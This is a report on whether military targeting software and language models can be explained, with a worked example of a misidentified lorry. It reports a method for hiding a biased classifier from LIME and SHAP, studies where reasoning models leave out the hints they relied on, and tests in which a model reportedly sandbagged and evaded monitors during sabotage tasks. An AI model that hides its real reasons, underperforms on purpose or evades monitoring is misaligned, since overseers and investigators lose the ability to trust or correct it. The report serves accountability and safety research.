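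In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four explanation methods to three detectors and scored how much the maps changed after scrambling. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods. Faster R-CNN, whose published accuracy was about the same, scored 1 with two of them and 5 with the other two. They conclude that the choice of detector matters more than the choice of explanation method. The ranking is tentative because the scores are the researchers' visual judgements of 15 pictures, but it suggests that an army should test the detector and the explanation tool together before buying either.

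### Deceiving the tool

LIME and SHAP explain a classifier by testing it on altered inputs, which tend to look artificial. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that exploit this. They took a classifier that relied only on a sensitive attribute, such as a defendant's race, and added a program that predicted whether an input was real or altered. The combined classifier used the sensitive attribute for real inputs and an irrelevant feature for altered ones, so the explanation tool, which relied mostly on altered inputs, reported the irrelevant feature.

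On records of 6,172 criminal defendants, LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first in every test case and SHAP did so in 84%. On data about 1,994 communities, both ranked it first in every case. SHAP was harder to fool when the attackers used two irrelevant features, because it has to spread credit over several inputs. The deception then removed race from first place in 67% to 71% of cases. The wrapped classifiers built to fool SHAP agreed with the original biased classifier on only 75% to 91% of real cases.

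Slack and colleagues fooled explanation tools on tables of records, not images. Their method would probably also work against tools that cover parts of a picture with grey patches, since a network could easily learn to spot the patches. A supplier might use it to hide that its system rates people by neighbourhood. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. Slack and colleagues also report that a classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an army could guard against this with little extra work by running both.

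### When the tools disagree

Running several tools can produce conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often run into such disagreements. The researchers then compared six methods on a standard image network. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the importance of image regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank pixels, was 0.001, or practically none.

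LIME and SHAP hid the same regions of the same pictures, so they would tend to share the same errors, and their agreement is only limited evidence that they are right. The disagreement may look worse than it is, because two maps can rank individual pixels differently and still highlight the same part of a lorry. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

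### What credit cannot tell you

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can work out from the credits how the model would respond to a change. The lorry example shows why this is difficult. Here is a second system that produces exactly the same Shapley values as the first, 0.25, 0.475 and 0.075:

| Inputs present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
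|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Second system | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

If the location record turns out to be wrong, the first system's score falls to 0.35 and it would not nominate the lorry. The second system's score falls only to 0.72, so it would still nominate the lorry, and no single correction would change that. An investigator who had only the Shapley values could not tell which system had been used, and so could not say whether the faulty record caused the death.

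Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. It covers any method whose credits add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, and which treats each feature separately when features don't interact. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. For models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, they show that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity here is the worst-case chance that the user detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the worst-case chance that she correctly rules it out when the model doesn't. Someone who guesses at random without looking at the model achieves the same trade-off between the two. The credits do no better because they depend partly on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be a blank picture very unlike the one in question.

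The worst case might be rare, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict from the credits whether the output would rise, or change much, if one feature changed a little. On the three image datasets, every method, including LIME and the simple gradient, performed close to random guessing. On tables of records, the simpler methods sometimes did much better than chance. The image task concerned single pixels, which matter little to an analyst asking about a set of rails, so it doesn't show that region-by-region tests fail.

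Their alternative is to rerun the model many times with changed inputs. For a feature of ten pixels, and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which the model is sensitive to the feature, with no false alarms. At a fiftieth of a second per run, that takes nearly seven minutes, which is fast enough for an investigation.

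### Small objects seen from above

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs in which the object fills much of the frame, but objects in aerial images can be tiny. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) tested explanations of a detector on 20 aerial images between 4,654 and 7,297 pixels long, in which the objects had a median length of 124 pixels and four were shorter than 30. The detector processes an image in patches, and the experiment explained its highest score for a category. Integrated Gradients therefore marked one object and assigned zero importance to everything outside the patch with that score, including other objects of the same kind. An analyst who saw one lorry highlighted in a row of five might wrongly conclude that the detector had scored the other four as harmless.

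The closest match to a drone operator's task is in conservation. *On Thin Ice* (2025) trained a detector on 1,974 drone pictures of seals on ice in Alaska, and applied heat maps, LIME and altered pictures to it. The detector scored 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of precision but only 0.69 on recall, the share of seals it found. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, which uses the same pictures, chose two finer-grained relatives of Grad-CAM because the animals were small. It applied LIME to false detections and treated the result as evidence for retraining the detector on new or altered pictures. This is useful to developers, who can study many errors without time pressure, but it doesn't establish how often a tool would give the right reason for a single false detection.

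Armies use synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radio echoes, because it works at night and through cloud. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports that heat-map methods designed for ordinary photographs often miss the structure of targets in radar images, and proposes one designed for radar. Targets in these images appear as patterns of bright echoes, so even an accurate heat map would mean little to an officer without radar training.

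*Feature salience* (2026) suggests that many convincing heat maps may be right by coincidence. It argues that attribution methods tend to favour whatever stands out visually, which in many test pictures is also what matters. In medical scans, for example, lesions often contrast with the tissue around them. The same could happen with infrared pictures, where a warm engine glows against cold ground. A map centred on the engine would look sensible whether the classifier had used the engine or the shape of the field behind it.

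Researchers have also become more cautious about the tests themselves. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that results from hiding parts of a picture depend on the size of the parts, what replaces them, and whether testers track the score for the predicted category or the correct one. If a lorry is wrongly labelled a launcher, testers need to track the score for "launcher", not "civilian lorry", to test the reasons for the mistake. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey, describes a deletion test for detectors that also counts how far the box moves. If hiding the rails cuts the confidence from 0.86 to 0.31 and the new box overlaps half of the old one, the result is 0.5 × 0.31 / 0.86, or 0.18. Ignoring the box would give 0.36 and make the rails seem less important.

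### How the methods score

The marks below are judgements based on these tests. Contrast means finding the smallest change that would have kept the lorry off the list.

| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Contrast | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fair: passes scrambling tests, but too coarse for small objects | Poor: invisible changes to a picture can alter heat maps | No | Poor: no warning when the map misleads |
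| D-RISE | Fair to good: highlighted planted markers | Fair: random masks, so repeated runs can differ | No | Fair: can explain missed objects, but gives no warning |
| LIME | Fair: fails when one feature can replace another | Poor: depends on random samples | No | Fair: its fitting error can serve as a warning |
| SHAP | Fair: divides credit exactly for a few inputs, but can mislead about changes | Fair: depends on the baseline | No | Poor: the credits add up even when they mislead |
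| Counterfactuals | Good for the change tested | Poor: several small changes may qualify | Yes | Fair: can report that no permitted change is enough |
| Readable models | Good for the readable part | Good for the readable part | Yes, if the inputs are few | Fair: leaves the image network unexplained |

An army could combine the methods to cover some of these weaknesses. It could merge records with a readable rule, use a heat map to suggest which parts of the picture to examine, and rerun the classifier with those parts changed to confirm how they affected the score. An analyst would have time for the first two steps, and an investigator would have time for all three.

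There is least evidence about wrong identifications, the cases that lead to wrongful killings. *Soft-CAM* measured faithfulness only on pictures that its models had classified correctly, and Petsiuk and colleagues based their main scores on all of a detector's detections, most of which may have been right. A tool could do well on both tests and still give a wrong explanation in the rare case when a classifier mistakes sand, shadow and a tarpaulin for a launcher. To find out, testers would need to measure the tool's error rate on targets that the classifier wrongly nominated during exercises.

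## Can a language model explain its own targeting advice?

An image classifier returns a score, and engineers have to build a separate tool to explain it. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, can write out reasons for its advice when asked. Within seconds, an analyst could read a plain-English explanation of why the lorry by the barn is on the target list. But the same opaque network produces both the reasons and the advice, so testers have to check whether the reasons reflect how the model reached its advice, just as they would check a heat map.

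### What the press reported and what anyone has confirmed

During the 2026 war with Iran, Military Times reported that Maven used Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. The article gives no source for either claim, and other accounts are more guarded. The Washington Post, citing three unnamed people familiar with the system, described Claude as embedded in Maven, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). According to The Decoder, the Post credited the system with suggesting and prioritising hundreds of targets. The Guardian credited Palantir's system, not Claude in particular, with using automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike, which is different from drafting a justification and need not involve a language model.

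Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) contradicts the Military Times account. It describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together but does not itself recommend targets. Its source for this is Shashank Joshi, a journalist at The Economist.

Less is on the record about what the language models in Maven do. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026) in March that "it's our stack that runs the LLMs" (large language models). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank that saw unpublished Palantir documents, confirms that Claude has powered Maven's language-model functions. It lists tools for analysing uploaded documents, building assistants and making new functions without writing code, but none that justifies strikes. The closest is a library of rules on sharing intelligence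 with allies, though a user could perhaps build a tool for drafting legal arguments. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, but this doesn't establish which part of Maven identified them.

It is therefore well established that a language model runs inside the platform, but not that it ranked targets or wrote legal arguments. Whether a model can explain such output matters either way, because current models can easily produce it. CSIS notes that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have also agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, though it was unclear which of their models, if any, Maven would use.

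### Three kinds of text in the file

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely every possible next piece is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one, often with some randomness. The model keeps no separate record of why it gave one piece a higher probability than another.

Suppose the army connects such a model to the lorry classifier. The model receives the score of 0.86, the phone signal, a villager's report that the lorry carries melons, and an eight-year-old database entry that lists the barn as a weapons store. It ranks the lorry third out of 40 candidates. An investigator might later find three things in the file that look like explanations:

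- **A justification written after the answer.** The officer asked why the lorry ranked third, and the model wrote that it had a launcher's outline and that an enemy phone had been nearby. By then the ranking was already part of the text, and the model only had to continue with something that fitted it. The justification shows what argument the officer read, but it is weak evidence of what produced the ranking. A tester could check how weak by altering the file so that the lorry ranks thirtieth and asking again. If the model defends that ranking just as fluently, its first defence was worth little.
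- **Reasoning text written before the answer.** Some models, called reasoning models, write out pages of working first, often known as a chain of thought. This text can really influence the ranking, because every later word depends on it. Testers can measure the influence by cutting the working short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. But the four inputs can also affect the ranking directly, without the working ever mentioning them.
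- **A list of the sources consulted.** If the model wrote the list, it is another piece of self-description and may omit the document that mattered most. If the surrounding software logged each document as it passed it to the model, the list is a record of fact. It proves that the old entry was among the inputs, but not that the entry made a difference.

### Planting a hint

Testers can check reasoning text much as they would check an image tool, by planting something that they know will drive some of the answers. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their experiments and repeats the design on other models. The researchers took multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it or information from a leaked answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked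 whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint:

acknowledgement rate = (answers the hint changed, with the hint mentioned) / (all answers the hint changed).

When the models used a hint to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning text 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time. The reasoning texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so an investigator can't assume that a detailed explanation is an honest one. Training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates a little and then stopped helping. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

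These rates determine how much an investigator can infer when the text does not mention something. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the old entry about the weapons store did or did not drive the lorry's ranking, and the reasoning text doesn't mention it. At an acknowledgement rate of 25%, the chance that the entry was responsible falls only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

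At a rate of 90%, it would fall to about 9%. This assumes that the texts never blame an entry that made no difference.

Young's own results cover almost that whole range. He tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with six types of hint. Acknowledgement rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and they depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. An army would therefore have to test the model it meant to use. The rates were lowest for hints about an earlier answer (35.5%) and an authority's opinion (53.9%). Both have close counterparts in targeting, such as an existing entry that lists a site as military, or a commander who expects to find launchers in a district.

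These figures are approximate. Young reports that three ways of judging the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The questions were also exam questions, and planted hints may differ from the influences that affect real advice. *Lie to Me* cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. Database entries used in targeting are usually right, so if this pattern carries over, a model may rely on one without mentioning it, even in the rare case when it is wrong.

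The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions. One sign is that a model answers "yes" to two contradictory questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter, and gives different arguments each time. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful.

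Reasoning text is still worth keeping, because it contains much more than the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched for related words in the reasoning text and the answer:

| Where the text mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
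| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An army that stored only the answers, and not the reasoning text, would have lost the evidence in more than half of the cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest acknowledgement rate in the companion study, mentioned the hint only in its reasoning text in 92.5% of cases, so an officer who read only its answers would have had almost no warning.

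These shares are uncertain because they come from a word search. The search counted words like "source", "pattern" and "sequence", which can easily appear in a long discussion of a science question without referring to the hint. It also missed paraphrases. The share of cases with no real acknowledgement anywhere could be higher or lower than 11.8%.

Reasoning text is better evidence that a factor influenced a ranking than that it didn't. An investigator who reads there that the barn's old listing decided the ranking has a good lead she can test, but she can't rule the listing out if the text contains only other reasons.

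### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

The 2025 experiments used models that are now old, but at least one newer model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning text can detect what they are looking for, usually misconduct. It differs from faithfulness, because an accurate text can still leave out what the reader needs. Astra's model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

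OpenAI found that Astra can control its reasoning text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign that the model hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text. The tests concerned misconduct, not honest mistakes about lorries. But an investigator would want to assume that nobody has edited the reasoning text for her benefit, and that assumption is less safe if the model can control what it writes there.

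Later models may write out less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times so the model can do more computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

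### Tracing the computation itself

Researchers can also ignore what the model writes about itself and examine the network's calculations. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that lead from a particular prompt to a particular output. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Train a second, more readable network to imitate the calculations in the model's layers. It uses millions of "features", only a few of which are active at once, and many of them match a recognisable idea, such as "Texas".
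2. Run the prompt and record which features become active. Whatever the readable network fails to reproduce goes into the graph as an error term.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and delete the weak links.
4. Have people inspect the remaining features, name them and group similar ones.
5. Check the graph by changing the original model. If the graph is right, suppressing a feature should change the output in the way it predicts.

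For example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas leading to "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is like hiding part of a picture from the image classifier, except that the researchers changed an idea inside the network.

The same research gives a clear example of an unfaithful justification. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, which the network had not used. In another case, a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation. The model's written working looked like an ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggestion to invent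 an intermediate step that would lead to it.

Anthropic's researchers found that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They estimated that understanding one graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each of the 2,000 targets that officials attributed to the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign took three hours, the work would take 6,000 hours, or about three years for one full-time researcher. An investigator needs to explain only one strike, so the hours would be manageable. But that strike may not fall into the quarter that the method can explain, and the prompt behind a real nomination might run to many pages.

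The original method also did not explain attention, the mechanism a language model uses to select which earlier parts of the text to draw on at each step. Its graphs could show that the old database entry contributed to the lorry's ranking, but not why the model drew on that entry instead of the villager's report about melons. Anthropic's researchers extended the method to attention later in 2025, and others released software that draws graphs for small open models. Neither development made the method routine for a large model reading long documents.

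Probes need less computation. A probe is a simple classifier that engineers train on the network's internal numbers to detect one thing, such as which answer the model is heading for. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study that used probes to show that models often settle on an answer early and then go on writing reasoning that no longer affects it. An army could run a probe on every nomination, but a probe detects only what engineers trained it to detect. One trained to detect early commitment would show the analyst that the later reasoning didn't affect the answer, but not what the model based the answer on.

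### Why records of sources may serve better

Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that it can be hard to reconstruct how more complex systems arrived at a recommendation. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that he urged policymakers to consider whether people can audit a system's decisions afterwards.

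A log of inputs makes this easier, because an investigator can experiment with it. Suppose the software stored the four documents about the lorry, the instructions to the model, its version and its settings. An engineer runs the model 100 times on all four documents, since its output varies, and it puts the lorry in the top ten 92 times. She then removes one document at a time:

| Document removed | Times the lorry ranked in the top ten, out of 100 |
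|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Classifier score | 58 |
| Phone signal | 89 |
| Old entry about the weapons store | 17 |
| Villager's report | 97 |

These invented figures would show that the old entry mattered most, whatever the model wrote about outlines and phones. An investigator could also use the log to find the people behind the entry, because a database entry has an author, a date and an office that should have reviewed it. A sentence such as "the site has a history of military use" would not help with this unless someone could connect it to a record.

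This kind of replay is possible only if the model is still available. After a contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". According to CSIS, this requires suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court. If Palantir replaced Claude without keeping the version that advised on a strike, an investigator could read the log but could not rerun the advice, and a different model's response to the same documents would prove little about the original advice.

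Even a complete log doesn't contain what the model learned in training, which might include a general association between barns and hidden weapons. If another program summarised the documents first, the log may hold only the summary. Two entries may also repeat the same original report, and then, as with the rails and the cab, removing only one changes little. These problems are harder to find when there are many sources. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added more.

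The most serious omission is information that never reached the system. Before the strike on the Iranian school, an analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* takes this from Bloomberg's account of an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published. Even a complete log of Maven's inputs would not have contained the analyst's note. Investigators therefore also need access to other offices' records, so that they can compare the log with what those offices knew.

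### If the machine writes the legal justification

Suppose the model also drafts the legal case for attacking the lorry. The draft contains three claims: the vehicle is a rocket launcher, it stands at a known weapons store, and no civilians are recorded within 200 metres. The draft could be legally useful even if it doesn't reflect the model's actual reasons for recommending the attack, because the legal duty concerns facts about the target, and an officer can check each claim.

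The draft's weakness is that it is written to support a conclusion already reached. A model that has to justify every target on a list will produce a justification for the farmer's lorry as well. "No recorded civilian presence" may be literally true because nobody recorded the family in the barn. Reviewers could also ask for the best case against the strike and require a logged source for every factual statement in both documents. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Palantir moved in this direction after the school strike by building tools to re-examine intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. Such tools can find contradictions only among the records they can read, and Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data.

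Machine-written justifications would also make human decisions harder to investigate. An officer's own written reasons for a strike are evidence of what she believed, even if her account is imperfect, but signing a paragraph that a model wrote is evidence only that she signed it. An investigator would need to know how long she had the draft open, which sources she looked at and whether she changed anything. An army could keep a record of what she believed by asking her to write down her own reasons before she sees the draft.

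## Do operators need explanations, or are tested reliability and training enough?

Heat maps can mislead, and a language model's account of its advice may leave out what mattered most. An army might therefore prefer to spend its money on testing targeting software and training the people who use it. Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher who writes about military AI, has argued for moving in this direction. He thinks soldiers need to be able to predict what a system will do and when it will go wrong, and that they can learn this by working closely with it, as a handler learns to predict a dog.

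### The handler and the dog

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that people use the word "trust" for four qualities: being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. An opaque system can be trusted as reliable and capable if it works as intended under many test conditions. If it also holds back whenever the target is unclear or many civilians are nearby, Wood would even call it ethical, in a loose sense. None of this requires seeing inside the system, just as we trust other people without seeing into their minds.

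He thinks that trust depends more on familiarity. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Armies already send dogs into combat without being able to explain the dogs' decisions. The handler senses when the dog is likely to misbehave and decides when to let it off the leash.

Wood would give soldiers a similar feel for software by involving them while engineers are still training it. They would learn what data the engineers used, watch the system make mistakes, and try to trick it into making more. After a mission they would help trace faults and have a say in any retraining. An analyst who had done this with the lorry classifier might have seen it mark farm lorries on sandy tracks as launchers. She would then be suspicious of a score of 0.86 for a lorry on such a track, without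 needing a coloured map.

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), Wood adds that a system is reliable only for a particular task and a particular user. A rifle that works well in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, but a marine who keeps clearing out the sand may still do better there than a novice in the laboratory. Similarly, an anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area and, like the radar munition near a harbour, may hit a civilian transmitter. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who used the missile there.

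The missile is a poor model for opaque software, though, because it follows a rule simple enough to state in a sentence, so its crew can predict its mistakes. The analyst can predict the classifier's mistakes only if she has seen similar ones before.

Wood also worries that explanations could do harm. A system that explains everything will sometimes give explanations that its users can see are wrong. He thinks this may damage trust more than giving no explanation, which at least makes clear that the human has to judge for herself. Explanations might also create a false sense of security that dulls a handler's intuitions. He doesn't conclude that armies should do without them. He thinks they could help a handler who already knows the system to predict its behaviour. He leaves it to research on real teams to settle whether they help or harm.

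### Where the analogy fails

Wood recognises that a dog can attack only one person at a time, while the same software may run on hundreds of drones, so one fault can appear in all of them at once. He concludes that handlers need closer control over software than over dogs. Shared software also has an advantage, because a mistake that one handler notices can serve as a warning to all the others.

Dogs and classifiers also fail for different reasons. A dog makes mistakes out of fear or frenzy, which a good handler can often see coming. Wood's causes of software mistakes include programming errors, bad or deliberately poisoned training data, and electronic interference by the enemy. These may give no outward sign. A score of 0.86 looks the same whether the classifier relied on the launch rails or the sand. A faithful feature attribution could give the analyst something like the warning signs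 a handler sees in a dog.

Familiarity also requires feedback. A handler usually finds out quickly whether the dog was right about a buried bomb. An analyst may never find out whether the lorry she approved carried a launcher, because it burnt and nobody went to look. Years of such work could make her comfortable with the classifier without teaching her when it is wrong. She does get feedback during training, where engineers know what each picture shows, which is a good reason to involve her then, as Wood proposes. But that feedback teaches her only about the conditions in the training pictures. Wood accepts that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, and he expects experienced handlers to know this. But even a familiar district can quickly become a new environment if the enemy changes its camouflage.

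A dog is also the same dog next month. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that engineers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. Suppose testers check 300 randomly chosen nominations and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

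0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. If retraining then changes what the classifier relies on, those 300 checks are evidence about software that nobody uses any more. The handler's feel for the system goes out of date in the same way, and she may not notice. An explanation tool could help here by showing developers whether the same parts of the same pictures affect the scores before and after an update. They could then warn handlers about what had changed.

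Closeness to a machine has its own dangers. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He suggests pairing handlers with software that engineers can load into replacement machines, so that nobody risks their life for the hardware. But a handler who is fond of the software might still be slow to doubt it.

### Deciding whether to use an opaque system

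Wood and Rebera think that, by default, a commander should not use an opaque system. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, so she should consider one only if she expects that without it she would run out of the judgement she needs for the decisions ahead. Even then, she should first look for a system that follows fixed rules, or for people who could take over some of the work.

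In one example, a commander can handle the current threats but could not cope if the enemy opened another front. She might then use an opaque system to sort surveillance data, or let an autonomous system shoot down incoming missiles and drones, while she makes other decisions herself.

The commander would also have to limit where and when the system operates, and she can't set sensible limits without some understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make. Wood and Rebera think explainability can help with this, though it cannot replace judgement. If she learns that the lorry classifier relies heavily on the background of an image, for example, she can keep it out of the farming district.

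An overloaded commander may misjudge how overloaded she is. Wood and Rebera concede that small lapses may go unnoticed. They would have tired officers wait until they have rested, and superiors withhold opaque systems from anyone who cannot gauge their own limits. But in the middle of a battle, a good officer on her third night without sleep may have no chance to rest and may be unusually willing to accept whatever the system recommends.

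### What people do when a machine disagrees

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) put participants in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight grey images, each for about two-thirds of a second, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed at random. The participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

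| | Experiment 1: 135 people, laboratory | Experiment 2: 423 people, online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% of cases | 67.3% of cases |
| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire | 61.9% of cases | 66.7% of cases |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answers. Those who changed their answers when it disagreed had been less confident at first, averaging about 49 out of 100 in the first experiment, compared with 66 for those who did not change. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants still changed their identifications in 65.1% of the cases where a machine that showed its verdict only in a text box disagreed with them.

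The participants were university and online volunteers, and the task tested their memory of a brief image. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to model how armed forces identify targets. The task resembles the analyst's position in one respect, since nobody told the participants whether they or the robot had been right. The robot gave no reasons for its verdicts, so the results don't show whether explanations would have made people more careful.

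A test record would have been enough to protect them. Suppose a person is right in a share h of cases and the system in a share p, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree on a question with two possible answers, the chance that the system is right is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + h(1 − p)].

If the person has a 72% chance of being right (h = 0.72) and the robot is only guessing (p = 0.5), the robot has a 28% chance of being right when they disagree, so she should keep her answer. If the robot is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), that chance rises to 78%, so she should switch. Someone who knew how often the robot was right could have made good decisions without any explanation.

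The analyst needs to know how accurate the classifier is in the conditions in front of her. A classifier that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only half the time on sandy tracks. If she relies on the overall figure, she will change her judgment when she should keep it. An explanation that highlights the sand could show her which figure to use. Testing and explanation work together in this case, because the explanation is useful partly because somebody has tested the system on sand.

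Training may reduce the tendency to defer, but the evidence suggests that a little knowledge could increase it. To study how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it in national security decisions, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to avoid the algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

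If soldiers are similar, a one-day course might leave them more trusting than no course at all. But the finding concerns knowledge people already had, so it doesn't establish how months of the training Wood recommends would affect the same person. Horowitz (2026), writing about states with nuclear weapons, expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents with Tesla cars, airliners and American air-defence units. It concludes that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and it recommends changes to design and procedures as well as training.

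### When an explanation adds something

Explanations often fail to improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites an analysis that combined 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance. Roughly half of the studies gave people explanations, and these did not significantly improve their decisions.

Guo and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose someone reasons perfectly, knows how inputs generally relate to outcomes, and has the system's output and everything that went into it. An explanation cannot improve her decisions, because the tool calculated it from information she already has. It can help only people who have not extracted everything useful from that information. An analyst is probably one of them. She may overlook the outline of rails under a tarpaulin, and she has no time to read every record behind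 a ranking. She may not even have seen all the records.

They then reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had most affected the system's verdict raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation, including some written by experts, changed their accuracy by between minus 2 and plus 1 points. The results seem to differ because people were poor at spotting fakes unaided, so explanations had a lot to add. On the book and beer reviews, most of the explanations contained little that people's own judgements had not already captured.

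Highlighting words at random also raised accuracy on hotel reviews by 7 points, and its range of uncertainty overlapped with that of the real highlights. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the explanation's content, for instance if any highlighting made people read more carefully. An army whose analysts did better with coloured maps would need to test random maps on another group before crediting the tool with the improvement.

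Explanations can also do harm without changing average accuracy. If they made every recommendation more persuasive, analysts might accept five more correct ones and five more wrong ones. Their accuracy would be unchanged, but they would have approved attacks on five more civilian lorries.

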